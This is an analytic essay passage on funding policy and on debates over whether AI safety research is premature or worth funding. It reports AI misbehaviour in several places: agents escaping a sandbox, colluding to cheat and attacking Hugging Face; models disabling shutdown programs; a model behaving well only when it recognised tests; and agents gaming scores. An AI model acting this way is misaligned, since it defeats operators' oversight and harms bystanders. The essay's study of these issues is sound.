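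The order also covers every federal agency with the legal power to award grants of this kind, so a researcher turned down by one agency will face the same restrictions at the next. It directs agencies to revise existing grants, as far as the law allows, so that a grant can be ended immediately if the work no longer advances the agency's priorities. A later president could revoke the order, but that might come too late for a team that had already broken up. Private funders could support some projects, but the National Institutes of Health alone has a budget of just over $47 billion a year, according to Truthout's *Don't Be Fooled*, an opinion piece critical of the administration.

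The order also doesn't require appointees to give reasons for refusing a grant, and it doesn't guarantee applicants any particular level of review beyond what the law already requires. But it does require agencies, where practicable, to make grant holders explain each withdrawal of grant money in writing.

The administration argues that the old system was political too. In the order, it complains of "unfocused research of marginal social utility", results that other scientists can't reproduce, and grants that promoted left-wing ideas. In *Researchers say this new Trump rule could destroy American science* (Nilsen and Freedman, 2026), a spokesman for the White House budget office says that grants already served "a far-left agenda". If reviewers did turn down good proposals because of their politics, that was suppression as well. But the natural remedy would be to stop judging proposals by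 their politics, and the order instead names some of the views that must be denied funding.

In late May 2026 the budget office proposed regulations that would give political appointees the final say on research grants (Vergano, 2026, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*). The proposal had drawn nearly 500,000 public comments by 13 July, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *New Trump Administration Rules on Federal Science Funding*. In September, after several senators objected, the administration withdrew a separate draft order that would have let a board veto grants from the National Institutes of Health.

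On 16 September a group of researchers sued the National Institutes of Health. According to Truthout, they claim that the agency screens grants and applications for 235 terms, including "gender", and systematically rejects applications that contain them. If this is true, applications could be rejected without anyone considering their arguments. But a word search is a crude way to find a viewpoint, since a study showing that gender makes no difference to a drug's effects would contain the same word. The list alone can't show which conclusions the agency wants to avoid. Comparing the flagged applications it rejected with any it funded would provide stronger evidence.

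## The charge that AI safety research came too early or distracts from present harms

AI safety researchers study how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and for years much of their work concerned systems that nobody could yet build. Nick Bostrom wanted some of the best mathematicians to postpone their work on theorems and help keep future machines under human control. His critics thought this safety work could wait. Some critics say AI safety research came too early to be useful, while others say it takes attention and money away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and mass surveillance.

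### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng made the best-known version of the charge that AI safety research came too early. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu. In February 2015 he told an interviewer that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he accepted that either might become a serious problem in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but thought it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

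Ng claimed both that the problem was remote and that he couldn't see how to make progress on it. If he was right about the date, almost any project would qualify for postponement under the Project Uranus test, because better tools would arrive long before anyone used the results. The research would fail Jamie Shaw's epistemic condition if nobody could make progress on it, even if the danger were close.

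Ng's Mars comparison is slightly unfair, because nobody was settling Mars in 2015, but several companies were already trying to build more capable AI. One of their founders, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling his company to Google. But an ethics board costs much less than a research programme, and Ng could have supported such a board without changing his mind about the research.

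### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, gave a fuller argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. AI will probably develop as energy and transport did, with many competing suppliers and gradual improvement.
2. People mostly deal with the problems of such technologies as they appear, and competition, liability and insurance limit the damage.
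3. To control a system, people usually need to know in detail how it does its work, and nobody knows this yet about future AI.
4. Money invested now will pay for more research later.
5. So most research on controlling AI should wait, unless there is a special reason to expect AI to develop differently.

Hanson argued that if an AI that scheduled a firm's taxis stopped collecting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI in charge of an army could do more damage before anyone cut off its supplies, but he compared this to a coup, which governments already know how to guard against. He didn't see why he should worry much more about someone else losing an army to an AI than about them losing it to a group of people.

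The special reason Hanson considered was a sudden jump in AI ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that a few breakthroughs might let a single AI overpower everyone else. Hanson thought the history of technology gave little support for this, and he was puzzled that many researchers rejected Yudkowsky's scenario but still considered early work a priority. Like David King on physics, he wanted to reduce the research but not end it, and he didn't object to small groups studying unlikely scenarios on small budgets.

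In the online discussion *Linkpost*, one reader complained that Hanson had offered his own argument for safety instead of engaging with the arguments for risk. The complaint is a little harsh, since Hanson did answer Yudkowsky, but Hanson's argument depends heavily on AI resembling earlier technologies.

Whether to delay funding the research also depends on how soon the problem will arrive. At a return of 5 percent a year after inflation, £1 million grows to about £7 million in 40 years but only £1.2 million in four. Waiting makes sense if the problem is decades away, but if it is a few years away, the extra money is unlikely to make up for the lost time, especially if there are too few experienced researchers to hire.

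People who worked on AI safety usually replied that research takes a long time and that nobody knows when the results will be needed. Suppose a research programme takes 15 years whenever it starts, and dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 60 years. Researchers have a 75 percent chance of finishing in time if they start now and a 42 percent chance if they wait 20 years.

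This is a good reply to anyone who is sure the danger is remote. But starting early helps only if there is something useful to do. If control depends on details nobody can foresee yet, as Hanson thought, early researchers might spend those 15 years studying the wrong kind of machine. AI safety researchers themselves disagree about how much theory can achieve in advance.

Hanson also expected concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, according to *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, a summary of a 2019 interview. In the interview itself, published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that people should usually wait for problems to "show themselves in a substantial form", though there could be exceptions. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had made a similar point in 2016, when he asked whether humans wouldn't notice an AI wiping them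 out and turn the computers off.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the checkpoints argument. They agree that people will have chances to intervene, but think the chances before anyone builds a superintelligence are far more promising than those after. A machine much better than people at planning and persuasion might find a way to stop them from switching it off. Swoboda and colleagues note that Schmidt has since become more worried, though mainly about people misusing AI.

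### What the incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) states that about 1,200 agents used a message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 took part in the attack. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's admission that highly capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

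This happened only 11 years after Ng's interview, and it is strong evidence against the idea that losing control of AI was a problem for later centuries. It is much weaker evidence that AI will soon threaten human survival. Engadget pointed out that the agents were in a research set-up with limited protections. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is sceptical that the agents were acting of their own volition, but treats the incident as a reason for concern.

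Ng responded that "these are engineering problems to be solved", according to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026). He compared AI to aviation, where engineers made planes safer by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. His answer implies that people can now work productively on controlling AI, so at least part of the problem is much less remote than his Mars comparison suggested. He could still fairly say that agents cheating on a test are not the evil AI he had in mind in 2015.

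The evidence for Hanson's argument is mixed. A problem became visible before a catastrophe, and engineers now have details to work with. But a warning sign is of limited use if the people who see it don't understand it. OpenAI's staff first noticed the agents' unauthorised activity in May, yet when heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage in early July, the people who dealt with it didn't know about the message board.

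Outsiders also learned less from the incident than they might have. OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only one week of the roughly two-month episode, according to The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The agents also attacked a bystander, so the company that lost control of them was not the only one to suffer. Hanson had suggested that liability and insurance could cover such cases. That might work for a break-in but seems much less promising for a disaster that bankrupts the insurer.

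None of this shows whether early theoretical research helped. The causes OpenAI gave included *reward hacking*, in which an AI earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Theorists had long warned about this kind of failure, often with the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. But a correct warning doesn't by itself prevent the failure, and Jackson and Ford thought AI safety researchers were as unprepared as everyone else. To credit the early work, we would need to identify a protection that came from it and wouldn't have arrived as soon without it. One failure at a company that may not have used what the theorists had learned isn't enough to dismiss the work either.

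### Whether talk of extinction distracts the public

In 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. That year the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American that AI companies were directing regulators towards imaginary scenarios. The charge returned in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) called talk of *existential risk* (here mostly the risk of human extinction) a "highly convenient" way for these executives to avoid known harms.

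One such harm comes from AI that does what its users want. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* gives the example of Lavender, an AI tool that the Israeli army reportedly used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. Research on keeping AI under human control would do little to prevent such uses.

Much of this criticism is about executives' public statements, however, and cancelling theorists' grants wouldn't stop those. Ng says that companies exaggerate the danger to get publicity, impress investors and persuade governments to block free competitors. Those motives may explain some of the statements, but they don't show whether the danger is real or the research is any good. Ng also has a business interest in AI's reputation, because he founded a company that teaches it.

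Swoboda and colleagues describe how the distraction might happen. Talk of extinction is supposed to attract investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, help companies steer those debates towards the future, and lead politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. They found little evidence for most of this. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

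These examples show that politicians could still act on present harms, but they don't show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. One of the seven researchers also works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development. Even so, the researchers concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

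*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best test of the claim about public attention. It reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated possible effects of AI by how capable AI was of causing them, how likely they were, or how much they would matter.

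The headlines about extinction led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people still considered more likely than extinction. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction even rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, where the extinction headlines lowered the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons. It didn't reappear in the third experiment, which had more participants, so it may have been chance.

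Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from following the news for years. They also didn't have to choose between risks, so they could express great concern about all of them. Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, not funding, so a foundation could have moved its whole budget from work on bias to work on extinction risk without affecting their results. According to the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, they showed that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

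### Whether the two kinds of work compete for money

Publicly disclosed grants show no sign of a collapse in funding for work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction from AI, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million to efforts focused on AI's present effects.

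This is weak evidence, because foundations may plan their grants long before they announce them, and the groups might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction. To show competition, someone would have to track the budget of a funder that supports both kinds of work and see whether one lost money when the other gained it. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Swoboda and colleagues did this.

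Whether research on superintelligence takes money from work on AI's present harms probably depends on the funder. If a public agency with £10 million for research on AI risks gives £2 million to theorists who study superintelligence, it has £2 million less for research on bias and surveillance. But if the £2 million comes from a private donor who would otherwise have spent it on malaria, the research on bias loses no funding. A critic may want that donor to spend the money on AI's present harms instead, but it might go elsewhere, which is the objection David Wark raised about particle physics.

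The two kinds of work may also compete for researchers, but some skills and results are probably useful for both, such as methods for finding out why a model made a decision.

AI researchers writing in Noema in 2023 went further, arguing that work on present concerns can also help prevent long-term catastrophes. If so, a funder worried about both would have good reason to start with present concerns. Swoboda and colleagues, responding to a similar argument, say that some dangers may be specific to very capable AI, and that funders may have to study those dangers to know which present-day measures would help.

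In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) objects to setting the long-term danger aside. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and he suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. He therefore thinks anyone who wants to dismiss the danger has to be extraordinarily sure of being right.

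Price's principle is a good reason to pay for some research on catastrophic risks, even while AI is causing other harms. Hanson could agree, since he accepted small budgets for unlikely scenarios. But a funder can't use the principle to determine how much to spend, or whether one more theorist would reduce the danger. Price accepts that time and money are finite, and recommends that people who study present and future risks work together.

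## Foundational AI safety work when little time may be left

Robin Hanson doubted that anyone could learn much about controlling AI before knowing how it would work. That doubt applies most to *foundational AI safety work*, which is theoretical research on agency, goals and reasoning that isn't aimed at fixing present AI models. Many people who do this research hold *short timelines*, the belief that AI able to automate AI research will arrive within a few years. So they have to decide whether to continue with problems that might take decades to solve.

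### The off switch in theory and in practice

One foundational problem is how to build a machine that lets people switch it off. Suppose an AI earns 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if people press its off button first. There is a 20 percent chance that they will press it, and the AI loses half a point if it disables the button. Leaving the button alone gives the AI an expected 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, while disabling it gives 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. An AI that only maximizes expected points will disable the button, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

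Giving the AI points when people switch it off doesn't fully solve the problem. If it gets 12 points, it does better by frightening people into pressing the button. If it gets exactly 10, the same as it would get if left on, it has no reason to interfere with the button, but it also has no reason to give up half a point to mend the button if it breaks. Theorists want to describe goals under which a very capable machine would leave the button alone, keep it working and build it into any new machines it designs, but no proposal has won general acceptance.

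Empirical researchers start from a model that already exists. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes how the team investigated AI models that seemed to resist being shut down. A model was given a series of maths problems and warned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when directly asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that the shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied.

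That answered a question about a real model convincingly and with little effort. But it doesn't help with the case the theorists worry about, a machine that understands the instruction well and has a reason to ignore it. Their example of a machine that counts points has a weakness too, since nobody knows whether future AI will pursue its goals as single-mindedly.

### The case for stopping

Critics have three main objections to funding foundational AI safety work under short timelines: it won't be finished in time, it occupies people who could do something useful sooner, and it may be heading in the wrong direction. The first objection applies to any exploration with a deadline, as with the farmer who has one season left to use a new seed.

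The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that did much to establish foundational work, came to accept a version of the first objection. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent AI would be more moral. They changed their minds, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on *alignment*, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. It concentrated on the foundations of agency from 2013 and on more engineering-heavy research from 2017. In January 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research (MIRI, 2024). Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

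MIRI's leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and politicians and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI's leaders expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AI reached a broadly human level. That is enough time for new theorists to train and do some work, so the estimate alone doesn't explain the decision. MIRI also thought the whole field had made very little progress compared with what was needed.

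MIRI said it was pessimistic about alignment research "if policy interventions fail to buy the research field more time", so its decision was not quite a rejection of theory. A successful halt would give theorists the years they need, which is a good reason to work on the halt first. But theorists also have to be in the field afterwards, and MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team later that year. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), a member of the team wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't yet found funding. This is a very small example of the risk that Enno Fischer saw in postponing research.

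Some of MIRI's staff valued the research more highly. One dissented in the strategy announcement, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research than to public campaigning, and that its work on agency could help regulators write safety standards. An employee commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. But people tend to think well of their own organisation's past work, and it is easier to influence discussions than to make a machine safer. When Roko (2024) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum what MIRI was doing, a member of its communications team replied that it still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

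### Unfinished work as a starting point for AI

A theorist with too little time to finish might still leave something useful behind. Vladimir Nesov made this argument on the forum LessWrong in April 2025. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues roughly as follows:

1. AI systems may soon be able to continue research that people have left unfinished.
2. How well people can direct those systems, and choose what they should work on, depends on how far people have already developed each line of research.
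3. If people leave nothing to continue, they will have to rely more on the AI's own judgement.
4. So partial progress is valuable even on problems that people alone couldn't solve for decades.

The argument works even for someone certain that timelines are short. Like Nesov, Nick Bostrom expected more capable successors to answer the hardest questions, but he concluded that some of today's best thinkers should set those questions aside. Nesov wants people to get as far as they can before the successors arrive, especially in decision theory and the study of agency. He thinks research on present models is more likely to be useful soon in any case.

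Partial progress on a problem saves little time if a much faster AI later finishes the work. Suppose a problem needs 20 years of human work, AI arrives in three years, and it then works 50 times as fast as people. Starting from nothing, the AI would need about 146 days. If people had already done three years' work, it would need 124. Saving three weeks might matter in an emergency, but it is a small gain for three years of human effort. Nesov's case therefore depends on whether the human work helps anyone choose better questions or notice wrong answers. Raising the chance of a sound theory from 30 to 40 percent, for example, would be worth far more than saving three weeks.

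One commenter compared Nesov's argument with the case for starting long studies of ageing now. AI can't recover data that nobody collected, but it may be able to repeat a theorist's reasoning in an afternoon, so the comparison makes theory look more urgent than it is. Another commenter suggested that if AI help is close, the most important things to have ready are a way to check an approach and some idea of whether it can work. For the off switch, that would mean spending the next few years working out exactly what a solution must do, and searching for one later.

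The commenter who replied in most detail accepted that half-finished work is better than none, but guessed, without giving a calculation, that short timelines reduce its usefulness "by probably a factor of 10". The commenter argued that time spent on theory is time not spent on present models or policy, that a flawed theory might lead future AI astray, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe their work still matters. That motive is a reason for caution but doesn't show that Nesov is wrong. The danger of a flawed theory seems more serious, because unfinished work that helps people direct an AI could also direct it towards a mistake.

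How much good a theorist gives up by spending hours on theory depends on what they would otherwise do. If they could do equally good work on current models, losing nine-tenths of the value of theory would normally be reason enough to switch. Someone who is excellent at mathematical logic but poor at running experiments might still do more good with theory.

Another commenter objected that the AI itself might be misaligned and untrustworthy. This objection applies especially to foundational work, because people would be relying on an AI to complete the theory they need to decide when to trust AIs. More human progress beforehand would leave less to the AI's judgement, but it would help only if people could still follow and check what the AI added.

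### Who would give the work to AI

Unfinished theory is useful only if somebody tells an AI to continue it. Nikola Jurkovic, replying to Nesov, pointed out that the leaders of AI companies, or the AI agents they defer to, would have to want the research done. He concluded that researchers should focus on making their agenda credible and getting wide agreement on how it would help, because otherwise their work might be wasted. He also suggested leaving engineering-heavy projects until engineering is cheap. In a 2026 test by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering but produced poor papers, which makes waiting on those projects look like good advice.

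John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agency, thought Jurkovic was focusing on the wrong people. He argued that no company was far ahead of the others and that none kept its best models private for long. If even one kept selling access, outside researchers could use its models to work on whatever they liked. They would need skill in using AIs as researchers more than a chief executive's approval.

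Another commenter answered that the companies would still have far more computing power than outsiders. If AI could automate research, the commenter argued, the companies might keep most of that power for their own projects, and outsiders would fall too far behind to matter. Wentworth replied that several companies had plenty of computing power and only one had to sell it. He also doubted that a shortage of it would hold back alignment research. He seems more likely to be right about decision theory, which needs few experiments, than about work that involves training large models. But an AI that reasons for weeks about a theoretical problem also uses a lot of computing power.

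Public access might also end. One commenter imagined models so useful for cyberattacks that companies would stop selling them, or sell them only to large, wealthy customers whose identities they had verified. If progress were also accelerating, a public model three months behind the best private one might be much weaker. Kirgis and colleagues had a mild form of this problem because they had to settle for Claude Opus 4.8. Wentworth was right that outsiders would have good models, but too confident that they would have almost the best.

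### What automated alignment researchers achieved

In August 2026 Anthropic released *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study that tests part of Nesov's first premise. In the study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small AI models, including deception, *sycophancy* (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking.

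Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. After another AI system checked the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received the model's scores on three to five tests. The agent never saw the test questions and wasn't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

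A method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, so raising a model from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 would score 50 percent. The best methods closed from 26 percent of the gap, for sycophancy, to 96 percent, for reward hacking. They also improved results on a test the agents hadn't been aiming at, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the treated models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed a model's abilities, but their check could miss a drop of about ten points.

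For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20 percent. But Anthropic also states that the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal, so at least one person came much closer to the agents than the averages suggest.

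The comparison also favoured the agents, which tried about 150 methods for a typical failure and saw the score each time, whereas the people had to submit an idea without testing it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the best of 150 noisy scores will somewhat overstate how good the method is. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher about $150, so this division would make sense even if the agents were only as good as the people.

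The study also bears on Nesov's second premise. In 30 runs, the agents began with a human researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, which seems to count against the need for human guidance, but all the agents could read the same published research. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. This comparison of single runs is weak evidence, but 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy followed one published technique. The agents benefited much more from published research than from an additional human idea. If the same is true of theory, a theorist who wants to influence future AI should publish unfinished work now instead of waiting to supervise it.

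All of this depended on tests that could score a method within minutes. Nobody has such a test for a theory of off switches, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The agents that did badly for Kirgis and colleagues ran on the same model, so the difference probably comes from the task. An earlier 2026 study, listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, found that agents beat human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. But researchers can measure success on that problem too, by checking how well the strong model performs.

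Cheating shows why a score matters so much. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in most of these the agent had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier result. A monitor can catch an agent that breaks a clear rule, but a persuasive, mistaken argument about the nature of goals breaks no rule, and its readers may be no better than the agent at finding the mistake.

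So the first premise now looks true of alignment problems with a good test, and unproven for most foundational ones. Some foundational work is proving theorems, and although a computer can check a sufficiently formal proof, it can't check whether a theorem's definition of, for example, "letting people switch it off" matches what people want from a real machine.

### Planning for 2027 or 2035

Researchers with short timelines often say that they should plan for the soonest date, because fewer people are prepared for it and the danger would be greater. Forethought questions this in its research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026). It defines *leverage* as how much good an effort would do if a particular timeline turned out to be right, regardless of how likely that timeline is. The note compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of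 2027, 2035 or 2045.

The value of preventing an AI takeover depends partly on how good the future would be without one. Two researchers at Forethought estimated this by multiplying the chances of avoiding four other problems, such as a tiny group seizing power or a catastrophic war. One of them gave these chances for 2027 and 2035:

- 2027: 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21
- 2035: 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.27

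By these figures, the future is worth about 30 percent more if the change comes in 2035 than in 2027. By the other researcher's figures, it is worth about 50 percent more. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

The 30–50 percent range makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The two researchers' values for 2027 were 0.21 and 0.044, almost a fivefold difference, and some of the inputs were guesses they couldn't fully explain. Forethought admits that the same exercise on another day could have put the shortest timeline first. It considers the general point more important than the numbers, and that point is sound, since preventing a takeover is worth less if something else then ruins the future.

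Forethought gives different advice to researchers and funders. Experienced people who can start work on takeover risk today should probably concentrate on short timelines, where they can reduce the risk more. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. More time would allow new organisations to grow and new researchers to train. The field's money and staff could also increase. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of both, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and eight years of growth at that rate would multiply them by two to six.

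The note isn't specifically about foundational work, but an invented example shows how its reasoning might apply. Suppose an empirical project would reduce the risk of takeover by 1.2 units if AI research is automated by 2027 and by 0.4 units if that happens in 2035. A foundational project would reduce it by 1 unit in 2035 but only 0.1 in 2027, the tenfold loss that Nesov's critic guessed. A funder who considers only these two dates should prefer the foundational project if the chance of the earlier one is low enough:

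| What the funder assumes | Foundational project is better if the chance of 2027 is below |
|---|---|
| Both futures are equally valuable, and theory loses nine-tenths of its value in 2027 | 35% |
| The 2035 future is worth 40% more, and theory loses nine-tenths | 43% |
| The 2035 future is worth 40% more, and theory loses only half | 55% |

Forethought's adjustment and Nesov's argument both strengthen the case for the foundational project, but the funder's view of the date matters more than either. A funder who is 80 percent sure of 2027 should choose the empirical project in every row, and one who puts the chance at 20 percent should choose the foundational project. Forethought adds that postponing work meant for longer timelines sometimes means losing something, so a funder who expects 2035 still has a reason to begin now.

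### Problems that decision-makers can't see

Another argument for foundational work concerns what happens after researchers solve the better-known problems. It comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency (Forethought, *Could AI help solve philosophy*). In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Dai calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and politicians can understand it, and *illegible* if it is obscure or falls in a common blind spot.

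Dai argues that leaders are unlikely to release an AI while a problem they understand remains unsolved, but may well release one despite a problem they can't see. Solving the visible problems therefore brings the release closer and leaves less time to solve the hidden ones. On this view, work on highly visible problems has little value and may even do harm. Making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

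If he is right, the results from Anthropic's automated researchers are less reassuring than they look. All ten failures were visible enough to have public tests. Chen and colleagues list unknown or rare failures as a weakness in their approach, because agents have no target without a test. A company could fix every failure it knows how to measure and still release the model with too much confidence.

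One commenter doubted the argument's assumption that leaders won't release a system while they can see an unsolved problem. A very visible failure doesn't always put customers off. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders will go ahead anyway, solving visible problems makes the released system safer without bringing the release forward much. Dai also reports a reply, which he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that people may have to solve visible problems first to gain the skills they need for the hidden ones.

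The same commenter asked for examples and worried that Dai would draw scarce talent away from pressing work into "fruitless navel-gazing". The worry is fair, because people could claim that almost any neglected idea is an important problem that others can't see. Dai's later list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, includes the problem that AI must be good at philosophy before people can rely on it for safety research. This is also a problem for Nesov's plan, because if AI becomes excellent at coding and experiments but stays poor at philosophy, it will be least able to continue the work he most wants to hand over.

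Dai's commenter suggested that people could leave most of these philosophical problems until they had built an AI that accepts correction. This is Bostrom's argument again, and it has some force, but it assumes that someone has already solved problems like the off switch. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai admits that he feels somewhat hopeless about making all these problems visible to the right people. He says one source of hope is explaining them to future AI advisers instead, but those advisers would also need to be good at philosophy.

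### Quick results and full understanding in interpretability

Researchers who study current models have had a similar dispute about long-range work. Many people in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside an AI model, hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why his team at Google DeepMind gave up that aim. The team now chooses problems that seem important for making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on tasks that current models already provide.

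The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts that people may be able to name. They kept improving the tool's technical scores without learning whether it was useful. When they tried it on practical tasks, such as detecting something in a model's activity under new conditions, the results were often disappointing, though it helped them discover things nobody had thought to look for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* therefore recommends checking after about two weeks whether a new direction shows any promise.

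A success at Anthropic also influenced the team. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had behaved perfectly in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers found and subtracted the internal pattern linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Their method was simple, and sparse autoencoders didn't do better. But they could do this only because earlier researchers had studied how models represent ideas, so the example also supports some less practical work.

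Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that researchers were still making plenty of progress towards full understanding, and were finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of how parts of a model work. He thought such understanding would make it much easier to work out what was going on when a model misbehaved. A commenter objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. That seems right if "full understanding" means that one person can answer any question about the model. Gao's aim is easier to defend if it only requires that people can investigate any particular question when it comes up.

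*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a position between the two, accepting that each side is right about some things and misses others. The two sides were already closer than their titles suggest. Nanda's team doesn't call ambitious work useless, and agrees that some of the field should follow its curiosity. Like Bostrom's claim about mathematicians, the team's claim is about what the next researcher should do. It expects curiosity-driven research to attract too many people because researchers enjoy it, so it wants that next person to do something more practical.

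A commenter on the DeepMind essay objected that this way of reasoning would itself prevent breakthroughs. Newton and Darwin, the commenter argued, couldn't have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both could be right, but Newton and Darwin are two more success stories chosen in hindsight. Neither expected the world to change completely within ten years, whereas many AI safety researchers now do.

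Nanda's team accepts that checks should be further apart in subjects where results take longer to appear. A theorist working on the off switch could hardly show much after two weeks, but it might be reasonable to ask after a year whether the problem had become clearer.

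## Ways to pay for long shots alongside urgent work

A funder who cares most about urgent problems can still pay for long shots through a *set-aside*, a fixed part of the budget for which urgent projects may not compete. In the earlier example of a funder with 100 to spend, urgent proposals worth 120 and long shots worth 20, strict priority left nothing for the long shots. A set-aside could give them 20 and leave 80 for urgent work. It prevents starvation however many urgent problems there are, and long shots don't have to wait years for their turn, as they would under the aging that computers use.

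### Set-asides and matched money

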